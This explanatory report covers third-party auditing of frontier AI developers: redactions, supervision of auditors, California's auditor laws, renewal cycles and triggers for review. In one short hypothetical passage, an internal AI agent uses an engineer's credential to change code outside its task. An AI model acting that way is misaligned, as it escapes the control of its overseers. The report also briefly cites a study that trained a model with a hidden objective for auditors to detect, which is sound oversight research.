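METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, opens with a warning that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The study used internal data and staff interviews to examine how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The study began before the embedding arrangement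 and is separate from it.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR is worried about. His argument is reasonable, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same one, and readers can't tell how much each motive contributed.

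The missing evidence matters more here because it was ambiguous. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't examine it.

### Partial remedies

Developers can reduce the risk of leaks by having auditors work in an environment the developer controls. OpenAI's protocols include a secure on-site environment, and METR's team at Anthropic uses Anthropic's hardware. Companies can safely show auditors more this way than they could by email. However, a developer that owns the hardware could monitor what the auditor searches for, so the terms should forbid such monitoring except in a security investigation.

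Evaluators also have to protect the information they obtain. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use a code name for it. These precautions are necessary, as METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

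Secure handling lets auditors see more, but it doesn't give the public more information. To address that, evaluators have gained the right to disclose that material was redacted. In its November study, METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Apollo and Transluce have similar rights at OpenAI. This improves on the process for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which the companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

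Declared redactions let readers know that something is missing, and a long list of them should reduce readers' confidence in the conclusion. But readers still can't tell whether the missing evidence supported that conclusion. METR also found that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret. A developer could make declarations more useful by setting a date for each redaction, by which it must publish the material or justify a further delay. Many details of how a company trained a model in 2026 will have little commercial value by 2028.

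The full version could also go to someone outside the negotiation. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes about access to the committee. The committee oversees OpenAI's executives, so it is a better recipient than the managers whose work Transluce examines. But it is part of the organisation under assessment, and its members have no duty to tell the public what they read.

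A regulator would be better placed to compare unredacted reports from several companies and notice, for example, if one developer redacts far more than its rivals on the same subject. Searches found no arrangement at either company for sending evaluators' full reports to a regulator. Developers would worry about leaks, and a regulator without technical staff might not understand the reports. Both problems are manageable, since banking and medical regulators already hold valuable secrets and employ staff who understand them.

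### What a certificate would need

OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. They may well produce valuable research, but a certificate for the whole company would also need evaluators for weight security and release decisions, using a common list of controls with stated pass marks.

The auditor would also have to choose its own samples of records and staff. Developers could still withhold evidence for a good reason, but doing so would need to have a consequence. Financial auditors must qualify their opinion or decline to give one if a client withholds evidence that could matter. An AI scheme could similarly treat a control as unproven, and therefore not passed, until the auditor has seen enough to judge it. Developers would then have a reason to find a secure way to share the evidence, because they couldn't get the certificate without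 it.

Redactions would need a similar rule. The certification body should read the unredacted report before it decides, including everything about internal-only models, and the public certificate should name each control whose supporting evidence is secret. Someone other than the developer would have to settle disputes over redactions.

Finally, the auditor would need a fixed term that the developer can't cut short, with enough access throughout to test whether controls keep working. A six-week visit can't support a year-long certificate unless someone keeps checking the controls after the visit ends. Of the five arrangements, only METR's at Anthropic looks suited to ongoing checks, but its published terms don't appear to stop Anthropic from ending it.

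## Who approves, assigns and disciplines auditors

An auditor with full access and a secure contract can still do bad work. Its client has no reason to complain about a lenient report, and outsiders can't see the evidence behind it. Someone else therefore has to decide who may audit frontier developers and act when an audit is poor.

### What each kind of supervision can detect

Accreditation bodies assess an audit firm by reading its procedures, visiting its offices and watching its staff carry out an audit. They repeat the full assessment at least every five years and check part of the firm's work at least every two years. They follow the international standard ISO/IEC 17011, which requires them to be impartial and bars them from selling the services they accredit.

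Firms that certify management systems have to satisfy ISO/IEC 17021-1. They can't advise on the systems they certify, and people who have advised a client must wait two years before auditing it. Someone outside the audit team must make the final certification decision. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for firms that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors need to know about AI.

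An accreditor that visited the firm auditing Alder could discover that nobody on the team understands biology, or that the lead auditor advised Alder last year. It would probably miss that the team accepted a weak excuse for a missing log, because it watches only a few audits and auditors are careful when they are being watched.

ISO/IEC 42006 also covers how a company manages AI. Attacking a filter is closer to laboratory testing, which has its own standard, ISO/IEC 17025. Accredited laboratories commonly take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends them samples whose contents it knows and checks their answers. An experiment at Anthropic in 2025 suggests that AI auditors could take similar tests. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data.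 A supervisor could likewise plant faults in a model and a set of logs, and approve only applicants who find most of them.

Registration gives the authorities a list of who sells audits, a channel for complaints and a way to exclude auditors. It provides little information about audit quality unless applicants have to prove something to get on the list, and registration with that requirement is a form of licensing.

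Inspectors assess whether the evidence in each finished audit supports its conclusion. This is the most direct check, but it comes after people have started to rely on the certificate.

| Supervision | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Missing skills, poor procedures, conflicts of interest built into the firm | Bad judgement in audits that the accreditor didn't watch |
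| Registration or licensing | Unknown or barred auditors, and hidden ties if someone reports them | Incompetence, unless applicants take a test |
| Inspection of finished audits | Conclusions that go beyond the evidence | False evidence that looks complete in the auditor's file |

### What accounting inspectors find

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the auditors of listed companies. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years. Inspectors choose some finished audits, read the working papers on the parts most likely to contain mistakes, and question the audit team.

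In 2021 they found a serious deficiency in 34% of the audits they reviewed. The figure rose to 40% in 2022 and 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024. The rate for the four largest American firms was lower, at 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024.

These figures count audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The company's accounts may still have been correct. Inspectors choose many of the audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but inspectors also examine only parts of each audit and can miss problems. The rates are therefore a poor estimate of how many audits are bad, but they show that licensed professionals working to detailed rules often sign opinions they can't support. AI auditors have fewer rules to follow and are unlikely to do better if nobody checks their work.

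Some evidence suggests that inspection improves audits. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors who could expect a PCAOB inspection with those in countries whose governments kept inspectors out at the time. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The countries that blocked inspectors may have differed in other ways too.

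Audit firms can also cheat on inspections. Former PCAOB employees helped KPMG obtain confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to examine, and KPMG altered its past work on some of those audits. It paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the case. A supervisor of AI auditors would hire from a much smaller field, so it would have to keep the audits it selects secret from people whose friends and former colleagues it inspects.

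Punishing an auditor also affects its clients. In May 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission permanently barred the accounting firm BF Borgers, whose defective work had gone into more than 1,500 filings, and every client had to find a new auditor at once. American companies had hundreds of other firms to choose from. If there were only five AI auditors and one did bad work, the regulator might have to choose between tolerating it and leaving that firm's three clients unaudited. Smaller penalties, such as barring one person or making a second team repeat the audit at the firm's expense, would help.

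Deficiency rates won't be much use for AI audits at first, because there will be so few audits. Suppose inspectors examine five in a year and find two deficient. The observed rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 85%, which is far too wide for ranking audit firms. In the first few years, a supervisor should inspect every audit and publish what went wrong.

### California's register of auditors

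On 9 September 2026 California became the first American state to regulate who may audit AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that day (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). One of them, AB 1405, makes the state's Government Operations Agency responsible for a public register of auditors, and bans anyone who isn't registered from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

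A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. California's SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to comply with their own published frameworks, so an audit of Alder against its framework would probably count. A study of whether Alder's models scheme against the company might not, so some current embedded evaluators could stay outside the register.

To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, its accreditations, the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. It doesn't have to pass a test. The Act requires audit teams to collectively have the necessary skills, but the agency must publish a notice saying that registration is not an endorsement.

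The independence rules are stricter. An auditor can't accept an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count as such a relationship, so developers can still pay their auditors. The agency or a court would have to decide whether an auditor's separate deal to promote the developer's products breaks the rule.

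Auditors also can't review their own work, so a firm that designed Alder's monitoring system can't audit it. An audit firm also can't assign anyone who was employed by Alder in the past 12 months and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An engineer who left Alder's weight security team eight months ago couldn't audit weight security, but this rule wouldn't stop her from auditing the biological filter.

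The 12-month rule covers only people moving from the developer to the auditor. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final Act bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an evaluator could apply to Alder days after delivering a favourable report.

The required contents of an audit report are good. The auditor has to state the scope, results and supporting evidence, suggest measures to correct each deficiency where appropriate, and describe whether the developer followed its own safety standards. The auditor must also list anything in scope that it didn't assess and any material gaps in its access, so it would have to disclose that Alder withheld 200 transfer records. But the report goes to the developer, and the Act doesn't require anyone to publish it.

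Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules on independence and reporting instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

Enforcement is the weakest part. The agency may investigate after someone reports a violation. It can refer the case to the attorney general, or remove an auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem. The Act doesn't provide for routine inspections. A developer won't report an auditor for being too lenient, and the public may never see the audit, so complaints are most likely to come from the auditor's own staff. The Act protects them from retaliation, but the MORSECORP and Georgia Tech cases show how much can depend on one whistleblower coming forward. The agency can write further regulations, and it should probably write one that requires someone to reread a sample of audits.

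### Designated verifiers

The other law, SB 813, creates a higher tier by letting the state designate auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Auditors don't have to apply, and developers don't have to hire an IVO.

Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must submit its qualifications and the tests and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest, and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO that take account of factors including misleading reports, poor records, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

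Each IVO reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, relevant changes in its governance and funding, and any changes to its application. The report doesn't have to include what the IVO found at each developer, so officials may not learn from it whether the IVO has ever failed a developer.

Where practicable, the agency should accept audits that a company has already undergone to meet substantially similar requirements. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 are candidates, but acceptance isn't automatic and someone would have to check for gaps. Those gaps would be large at a frontier developer, because neither sets a limit on what a model can do.

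Developers might hire an IVO to help them defend against lawsuits. In a case about harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit was done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the outcome. If one of Alder's agents damaged a hospital's computers and the hospital sued, Alder could cite its audit as evidence of care. But the wording covers the existence of an audit, whatever its result, so the hospital could presumably argue that the auditor had warned Alder about the fault that caused the damage. The original bill would have given certified developers a formal defence in injury cases. The weaker version is better, since a guaranteed defence would have made a lenient certificate very valuable.

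An analysis by the California Assembly describes an earlier version of SB 813 that included a state commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for AI systems. The final law drops the commission. Instead, the agency writes criteria for auditors and convenes working groups to help identify standards. California can therefore designate someone as an expert judge of AI safety without having decided what a developer must do to be safe.

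### When the rules start

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish application rules and criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the register of AI auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban covered audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | Not changed |

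The order gives December 2027 for the register and sets a May 2027 deadline for the IVO criteria, although the summary on Mondaq gives both dates for the register. Auditors will be able to register about a year before they have to. Neither the law nor the order sets a date for designating the first IVO.

### What the state's experts recommended in November

The order also asked for recommendations on stronger laws, and the agency delivered them in mid-November in its report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield, whose idea of licensed private regulators resembles the report's proposal.

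The main recommendation would fill the gap that SB 813 left. The state would set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn those standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

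The unredacted findings could matter more than anything else in the plan, because an official who read all of them could compare the auditors as well as the developers. The official could then ask why one firm never finds a weak filter when its competitors often do.

CalMatters reports that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or technical competence. The experts also want officials to consider assigning auditors to developers, a weaker recommendation than the others. That caution is hard to justify given how much auditors' reports improved in Gujarat under a package that included assignment. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep developers happy so that they get more work. A licence wouldn't remove that pressure, because a licensed auditor still needs clients.

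If the state assigned auditors, it would have to decide when a developer may refuse one. Alder should be able to object that an evaluator holds shares in a competitor or has handled secrets carelessly, but not that she was harsh last time. Someone other than Alder would have to rule on each objection, and the state should publish how many each developer makes.

The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service, and not to the supervision of auditors. The surcharge seems a mistake because it would make thorough audits more expensive. At a rate of 10%, for example, Alder would pay an extra $30,000 on a basic $300,000 audit and an extra $300,000 on a thorough $3 million one. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a fee based on the market value of listed companies, so the fee doesn't rise when a company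 buys a better audit.

In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours and is campaigning for the plan, adds that companies would have to prove that they comply. He says that if a company couldn't, a court could bar it from further development until it did. Because Alder would have to prove compliance, any records it withheld from its auditor would count against it.

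None of these proposals was law as of early December 2026, and legislators were due back on 7 December. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has said he supports independent verification. By default, a law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, when the first compulsory audits in Illinois are due to begin. Lawmakers could bring it into force sooner by passing it as an urgency measure, which needs a two-thirds vote, or by passing it in a special session, in which case it would take effect about three months after the session ended.

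### How an approved certifier missed a fraud

A licensed certifier with years of access can still fail badly. European law required Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, to have its quality system assessed by a notified body, a private certifier approved by a national government. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier with a good reputation.

PIP had approval to use medical-grade silicone, but it filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times, always with notice, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before visits. The certifier never examined the business records or had the implants tested. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP's founder later went to prison. TÜV Rheinland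 has always said that PIP deceived it too.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued the certifier. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it wasn't using the approved gel. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But once it has evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps needed to meet its obligations. The court left the question of whether patients could claim damages to national law.

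National courts then ruled differently. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017, but accepted in another case in 2020 that patients could in principle sue a certifier. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. By then more than a decade had passed since the discovery, which makes lawsuits a slow way to discipline auditors.

An inspector who read TÜV Rheinland's files would have seen proper visits to a company with orderly paperwork. The false evidence came from PIP, and exposing it required testing the product or comparing what PIP bought with what it sold. Likewise in AI, if Alder edits its logs before the auditor arrives, the auditor's file will look perfect. A supervisor therefore has to do some of its checks at Alder, without warning, and repeat the tests.

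The EU began tightening its rules in 2013, when the European Commission required joint assessments of notified bodies, in which experts from the Commission and other member states accompany the national authority. This made it harder for a certifier to seek out the most lenient government in Europe. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 kept the joint assessments and added yearly monitoring of each body, including a review of its work on a sample of devices. As adopted, it also requires notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least every five years and test some of its products.

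Under the stricter rules, fewer certifiers qualified, and those that did had long queues. In 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for many older medical devices, some to the end of 2028, partly because there weren't enough certifiers. An AI regulator that sets strict requirements from the start should expect the same problem.

### Whether supervision is workable yet

Business groups object that the state is approving auditors before anyone has agreed what a good audit is. The Business Software Alliance (2025) opposed AB 1405. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" in testimony reported by Citizen Portal, and warned that a register without clear standards would encourage bad audits and create distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supports registered auditors, called the bill a good first step and compared the need for it to the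 need for audited accounts.

Bennett was right that a register alone could mislead buyers, who could easily mistake a registration number for a mark of quality despite the agency's notice. But a register also helps develop standards, because it requires auditors to state which methods they use and why they trust them. The better response to her objection is to write the standards, as the November report proposes.

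A developer may also face several supervisors at once. Illinois will require audits from 2028, California may follow with different rules, and a CalMatters article published by LAist says that dozens of countries want compulsory audits. Five regimes could mean five audits of the same filter, which would waste the time of the few people able to do them. A single federal system would be simpler. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for compulsory federal vetting, done either by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, or by IVOs. Congress has not passed such a law, and developers are still releasing models.

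States can avoid much of the duplication without Congress. California's agency must already align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and avoid repeated audits. It may be most practical for one team to gather the evidence and then write separate conclusions for each law. Accreditation bodies have long recognised one another's decisions across borders, which is why a certificate from a German firm can satisfy a Japanese customer. Mutual recognition lowers standards towards those of the weakest member unless the members inspect each other, as those in the EU now do.

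Developers could also challenge the state laws in court. Wiblin expects them to argue that the laws violate free speech and that California is regulating beyond its borders. If a court suspended an audit requirement for two years, developers would have no more obligation to be audited during that time than they do today.

The most serious practical objection to state licensing is the shortage of auditors, which Wiblin acknowledges. If the state licenses only the best, most developers will have nobody to hire, but licensing everyone who applies would make the licence mean little.

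Licensing auditors by subject would ease the shortage of specialists. A firm could hold a licence for weight security but not for biology, and the state would assign a team whose licences together covered the whole control list. Accountants and security firms could check transfer logs, interview committee members and test office networks, which is ordinary work for them. Specialists would then be needed only for work such as measuring whether a model helps with a pathogen. If ordinary auditors can do half of the 75 person-years of work that 15 developers might need each year, specialists would still have to supply about 37, which is a lot for such a small field.

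People with the right skills also move easily between developers, regulators and funders. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues on California's frontier law, illustrates this. By the time it appeared in November, one contributor had joined Anthropic, two had joined the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, and one had joined California's Office of Emergency Services. A member of its advisory group had gone to OpenAI. Nothing suggests any of them acted improperly. But a regulator that excluded everyone with such connections would have hardly anyone left to hire, so its staff will need conflict-of-interest rules much like the auditors' own.

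Officials may not be able to judge the auditors. CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any American state, but it is understaffed and short of money, according to Third Way. A state official who doesn't know how to attack a filter can't easily tell whether an auditor attacked it well, and might check only that the report has the required headings.

But supervision needs far fewer experts than auditing. If each of the 15 audits takes five person-years, and inspectors repeat a tenth of the work on a third of the audits, the inspectors need about two and a half person-years of specialist time a year. A state could afford that even at salaries well above the usual government scale, and California, Illinois and New York could share a single team. Some checks don't need an AI expert. An official can plant a known fault and see whether the auditor reports it, or send two auditors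 to the same developer and ask them to explain why they disagree.

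## How long a certificate lasts and what ends it early

Alder could pass its audit and then switch off a monitor the next week, or train a model too capable for the audited safeguards. A certificate therefore needs an expiry date, interim checks, and rules for ending it early.

### Renewal in five existing schemes

| Scheme | Validity | Interim checks | Annual declaration | Revision of the requirements |
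|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO management-system certificates, including ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | Three years | Surveillance audit at least once a calendar year | None required | Review at least every five years; ISO/IEC 27001 went nine years between its last two editions |
| CMMC | One year at Level 1, three years at Levels 2 and 3 | None scheduled, but the government may investigate | Required at every level | No fixed schedule |
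| Cyber Essentials | One year | None | A senior person signs each year's application | Most years, usually in April |
| HITRUST r2 | Two years | Interim assessment after one year | None separate from the assessments | Usually more than once a year |
| AIUC-1 | One year | Technical tests at least every three months | Not found | Quarterly |

Under ISO schemes, the auditor makes a smaller surveillance visit each year between full audits to check whether the company has corrected earlier problems and handled complaints, and to sample the rest of the system. For recertification, the auditor assesses the whole system again before the certificate expires. According to *ISO 42001 recertification*, a guide from the compliance software company Sprinto, the main audit takes three to seven days, during which auditors trace about 10 to 20 AI systems from end to end. The audited company has 90 days to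 correct minor faults, and a major fault delays the renewal.

CMMC relies more on declarations. Its rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, schedule no outside visits during the three years. If the senior official doesn't submit the yearly affirmation, the Department of Defense treats the assessment as lapsed. Under the contract rule in the Federal Register (2025), a status also stops being "current" if compliance changes.

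AIUC-1 has the most frequent outside checks. A certificate lasts twelve months, with testing every quarter, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, which sells AI customer service agents. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists some of what outside testers must cover each quarter, including harmful outputs and answers outside the agent's intended subject. Sigman (2026), who works for Schellman, a firm that audits companies against the standard, writes in *What is AIUC-1?* that AIUC's own team helps the client fix gaps and then runs the technical tests, so the tests partly check AIUC's own advice.

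CMMC's timetable is now in doubt because on 13 July 2026 the Department of Defense suspended the phase that would have required most of the outside assessments, four months before it was due to start. Self-assessments continue, along with some assessments by government staff. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the department cited estimated costs of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessor, and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the two groups of businesses are similar, dropping the outside assessment would save only about a third of the cost.

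The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also complained that compliance was only "a point in time check". SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that she wants a more dynamic framework. Making checks both cheaper and more frequent will be hard unless software does much of the checking. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October.

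### How long a broken control stays broken

Suppose that Alder's two-person rule for weight transfers stops working at a random moment, and that an auditor checks it every T months. On average the failure happens halfway between two checks, so

average time broken = T / 2

Alder makes 2,000 transfers a year, which gives the last column of the table.

| Time between checks | Average time broken | Transfers in that time |
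|---|---|---|
| Three years | 18 months | 3,000 |
| One year | 6 months | 1,000 |
| Three months | 1.5 months | 250 |

This assumes that every check finds the fault. If a check finds it with probability d, the fault may survive several checks, and the average becomes

average time broken = T × (1/d − 1/2)

A quarterly test that catches a fault half the time leaves it in place for 4.5 months on average, compared with 7.3 months for a yearly audit that catches it 90% of the time. Quick, frequent tests can therefore be more useful than a thorough yearly audit, but only for faults they can detect. Quarterly log checks, for example, will not reveal that the release committee is afraid of the chief executive.

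ISO's yearly visits fall between these cases because the auditor checks only a sample of controls. If each surveillance audit has a one in three chance of covering a particular control, and the full audit every third year always covers it, a control that breaks stays broken for about 13 months on average.

Failures may be timed around audits. A developer that relaxes a control the day after the auditor leaves could go unnoticed for almost the whole interval between audits, so some tests should be unannounced.

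### How much models change during a term

Anthropic estimated in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling roughly every four months. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. If the trend continued, the growth over a certificate's term would be

growth = 2^(months / 4)

METR's figure for 2019 to 2025 was slower, at about seven months per doubling.

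| Term | Growth if doubling takes four months | Growth if it takes seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| One year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| Three years | 512 times | 35 times |

The 512-fold increase is only an extrapolation. If models could do 16-hour tasks when a three-year certificate began, they would be doing 8,192-hour tasks, about four years of full-time work, when it expired. Nobody has measured anything close to that. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, and the best models had reached that range by the spring of 2026. Its tasks are also mostly software work with a clear measure of success, and a model counts as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time. A model that can do tasks eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous.

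Even on the slower trend, a three-year certificate is too long for frontier AI. At one major release every 110 days, a company would release about ten models before its certificate expired. Safeguards that don't change can also weaken in practice, because attackers get better models too.

Findings about a model go out of date faster than findings about governance, so some controls need checking more often than others. A scheme could test filters and agents quarterly and review governance in full only at the annual audit.

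### Events that should trigger a review

A release or a break-in can happen well before a certificate is due for renewal. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to state the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. An auditor might write that a finding about Alder's agents is valid only while none of them can change the code that trains new models. If Alder gives one agent that ability, the finding lapses, even if the certificate has eight months left.

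AIUC's July submission on AI in finance, *Response to Consultation*, defines a material change as one reasonably capable of altering a system's risk, the effectiveness of a control or an earlier audit conclusion. Its examples include new safety settings, data sources or customer populations, and changes in the threat environment.

That definition suits a bank with a few dozen agents, but a frontier developer changes something on the list every day. Another AIUC idea, the "operating envelope", would help. The envelope is the set of tasks, tools, users and limits within which someone has approved a system to run. Alder could log changes inside the envelope and let the auditor sample the log each quarter, but it would have to report changes that go outside the envelope.

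The following table suggests definitions and deadlines for six triggers.

| Trigger | Definition | Who reports it, and when | Whether the certificate stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | A newly trained model, or a retrained one that scores at least 10% higher than the audited version on any agreed test of dangerous capability | The developer, before the model first gets tools internally and at least 30 days before release | Yes for models already audited; the new one isn't covered until its review ends |
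| Crossed capability threshold | A test result at or above the threshold, or too close to rule it out | Whoever ran the test, within two working days | Suspended for that model until the extra controls work |
| Change to a safeguard | Removing, replacing or loosening a listed control | The developer, ten working days before, or within 24 hours of an emergency change | Yes, but the control counts as unproven until the auditor retests it |
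| Serious incident | A control failure that causes harm or lets a person or model into a system without permission | The developer, within two days, with a full account within 30 | Yes, marked "under review", unless a minimum control failed; then the affected part is suspended |
| New internal use | Giving agents a new credential, tool or power to change a system, outside the approved envelope | The developer, before the use begins | Yes, but the new use isn't covered until the auditor checks it |
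| Revised control list | A new edition or an emergency amendment | The scheme owner, on the day of publication; the developer reports any gaps within 30 days | Yes, until the transition deadline |

The two-day deadline for incidents matches the EU Code's deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. AIUC defines near misses as events that could have become incidents but did not, because of timely detection, a working control or other circumstances. These could go into a quarterly report, since reviewing each one separately would take too much of the auditor's time.

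A developer could stay under the 10% margin by making small updates. Five updates that each raise a score by 8% would raise it by 47% altogether without triggering a review. The scheme should therefore compare each version with the last one an auditor examined.

Most reviews can be narrow. AIUC prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one where the company can show which parts a change doesn't affect. If Alder replaces its biological filter, the auditor needs to attack the new filter but doesn't have to recheck the transfer logs. The developer should have to prove that the rest is unaffected, because it knows best how its systems connect.

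### Suspension and withdrawal

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certification body suspends a certificate when a company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, refuses scheduled audits, or asks for a suspension. The suspension normally lasts no longer than six months. If the company still hasn't fixed the problem, the body withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope to exclude the failing part.

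CMMC's system is more automatic. A contractor that misses a few requirements can get a conditional status if it scores at least 88 out of 110 and the gaps are mostly minor. It then has 180 days to close them and pass another check. If it doesn't, its status expires and it can't win new contracts that require it. Government assessors can also investigate a contractor at any time, and their findings override its certificate.

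Automatic expiry suits AI auditing better because it doesn't require anyone to act against a client. A certification body paid by Alder would have a financial reason to give Alder another month. If the certificate lapses on a fixed date unless the auditor confirms the repair, any delay counts against Alder. But 180 days is too long for dangerous faults, since by Anthropic's estimate the length of tasks AI models can complete would nearly triple in that time. A frontier scheme might allow 90 days for faulty paperwork, 30 for a weak control that other controls can compensate for, and none for a failed minimum control on a severe risk.

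A suspension also needs consequences. A certification body would hesitate to suspend anyone if it thought that taking a widely used model offline could harm the hospitals and banks that rely on it. Suspending one part of the certificate is a more credible threat. If Alder's agent controls fail, for instance, Alder could keep serving its chatbot customers but would have to withdraw the affected agents' credentials and stop giving agents new tasks.

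A certificate should be withdrawn if the developer conceals an incident, gives false evidence, refuses access or fails to correct a fault by the deadline. The developer would then need a new full audit to regain certification. It should be able to appeal, as CMMC contractors can, first to the assessment firm and then to the accreditation body, but the certificate should stay withdrawn during the appeal.

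Later investigators need to know what the auditor saw. For outside assessments, CMMC makes contractors keep the evidence for six years, along with a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The assessor uploads the hashes to a government database. A developer could easily keep and hash its logs in the same way. A matching hash would show that nobody had altered a log since the audit, but a log that was false from the start would still match.

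Buyers also need to be able to find out when a certificate has ended. A public register could use labels like those AIUC suggests, which include approved, conditionally approved, restricted, suspended and due for reassessment. A logo on the developer's website isn't enough, since the developer has little reason to remove it promptly.

### One year at Alder

A workable cycle for a frontier developer would combine a full audit every year, tests every quarter and reviews triggered by events. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar cycle, but with continuous, automated monitoring of the fastest-changing parts. In this invented year, Alder releases three models and has one incident.

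| Date | What happens | Audit work | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | The certificate begins | None | All audited models and uses covered |
| 16 January | Alder reports a model due out on 15 February | Four-week release review | The model joins the certificate on release |
| March | First quarterly test | Two weeks; the auditor finds that a software update broke the two-person rule in February | Transfers stop for two days while Alder repairs it |
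| 20 April | An internal agent uses an engineer's credential to change code outside its task | Alder reports it the next day; three-week incident review | Agent part suspended until 12 May |
| May to June | A second model is due out on 5 June | Four-week release review, including the June test | Model not covered until 26 June |
| July | The annual audit begins | Six months, to the end of December | No change |
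| September | A third model is due out on 23 September | Four-week release review, including the September test | The model joins the certificate on release |
| December | The annual audit ends, including the fourth quarterly test | None beyond the audit | A new certificate begins on 1 January |

The April review finds that Alder had given the agent the credential in March without reporting a new internal use. If Alder had reported this, the auditor could have asked for tighter limits before the agent used the credential. In June the new model raises Alder's biological rating from moderate to severe, which adds ten controls to its list. Alder delays the release for three weeks, until the new controls work.

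The year includes one full audit, four quarterly tests, three release reviews and one incident review, nine pieces of work in all. The auditor does three of the quarterly tests as part of a larger piece of work, which leaves six separate engagements. Auditors are at Alder for about 39 of the 52 weeks.

### Cost, fatigue and the temptation not to report

The full audit, with ten specialists working for six months, takes 260 person-weeks. If each release review takes 20 person-weeks, the incident review 12 and the separate March test 8, together they add 80 person-weeks, or 31%. Across the 15 developers in the earlier estimate, annual demand for specialists would rise from 75 person-years to about 98.

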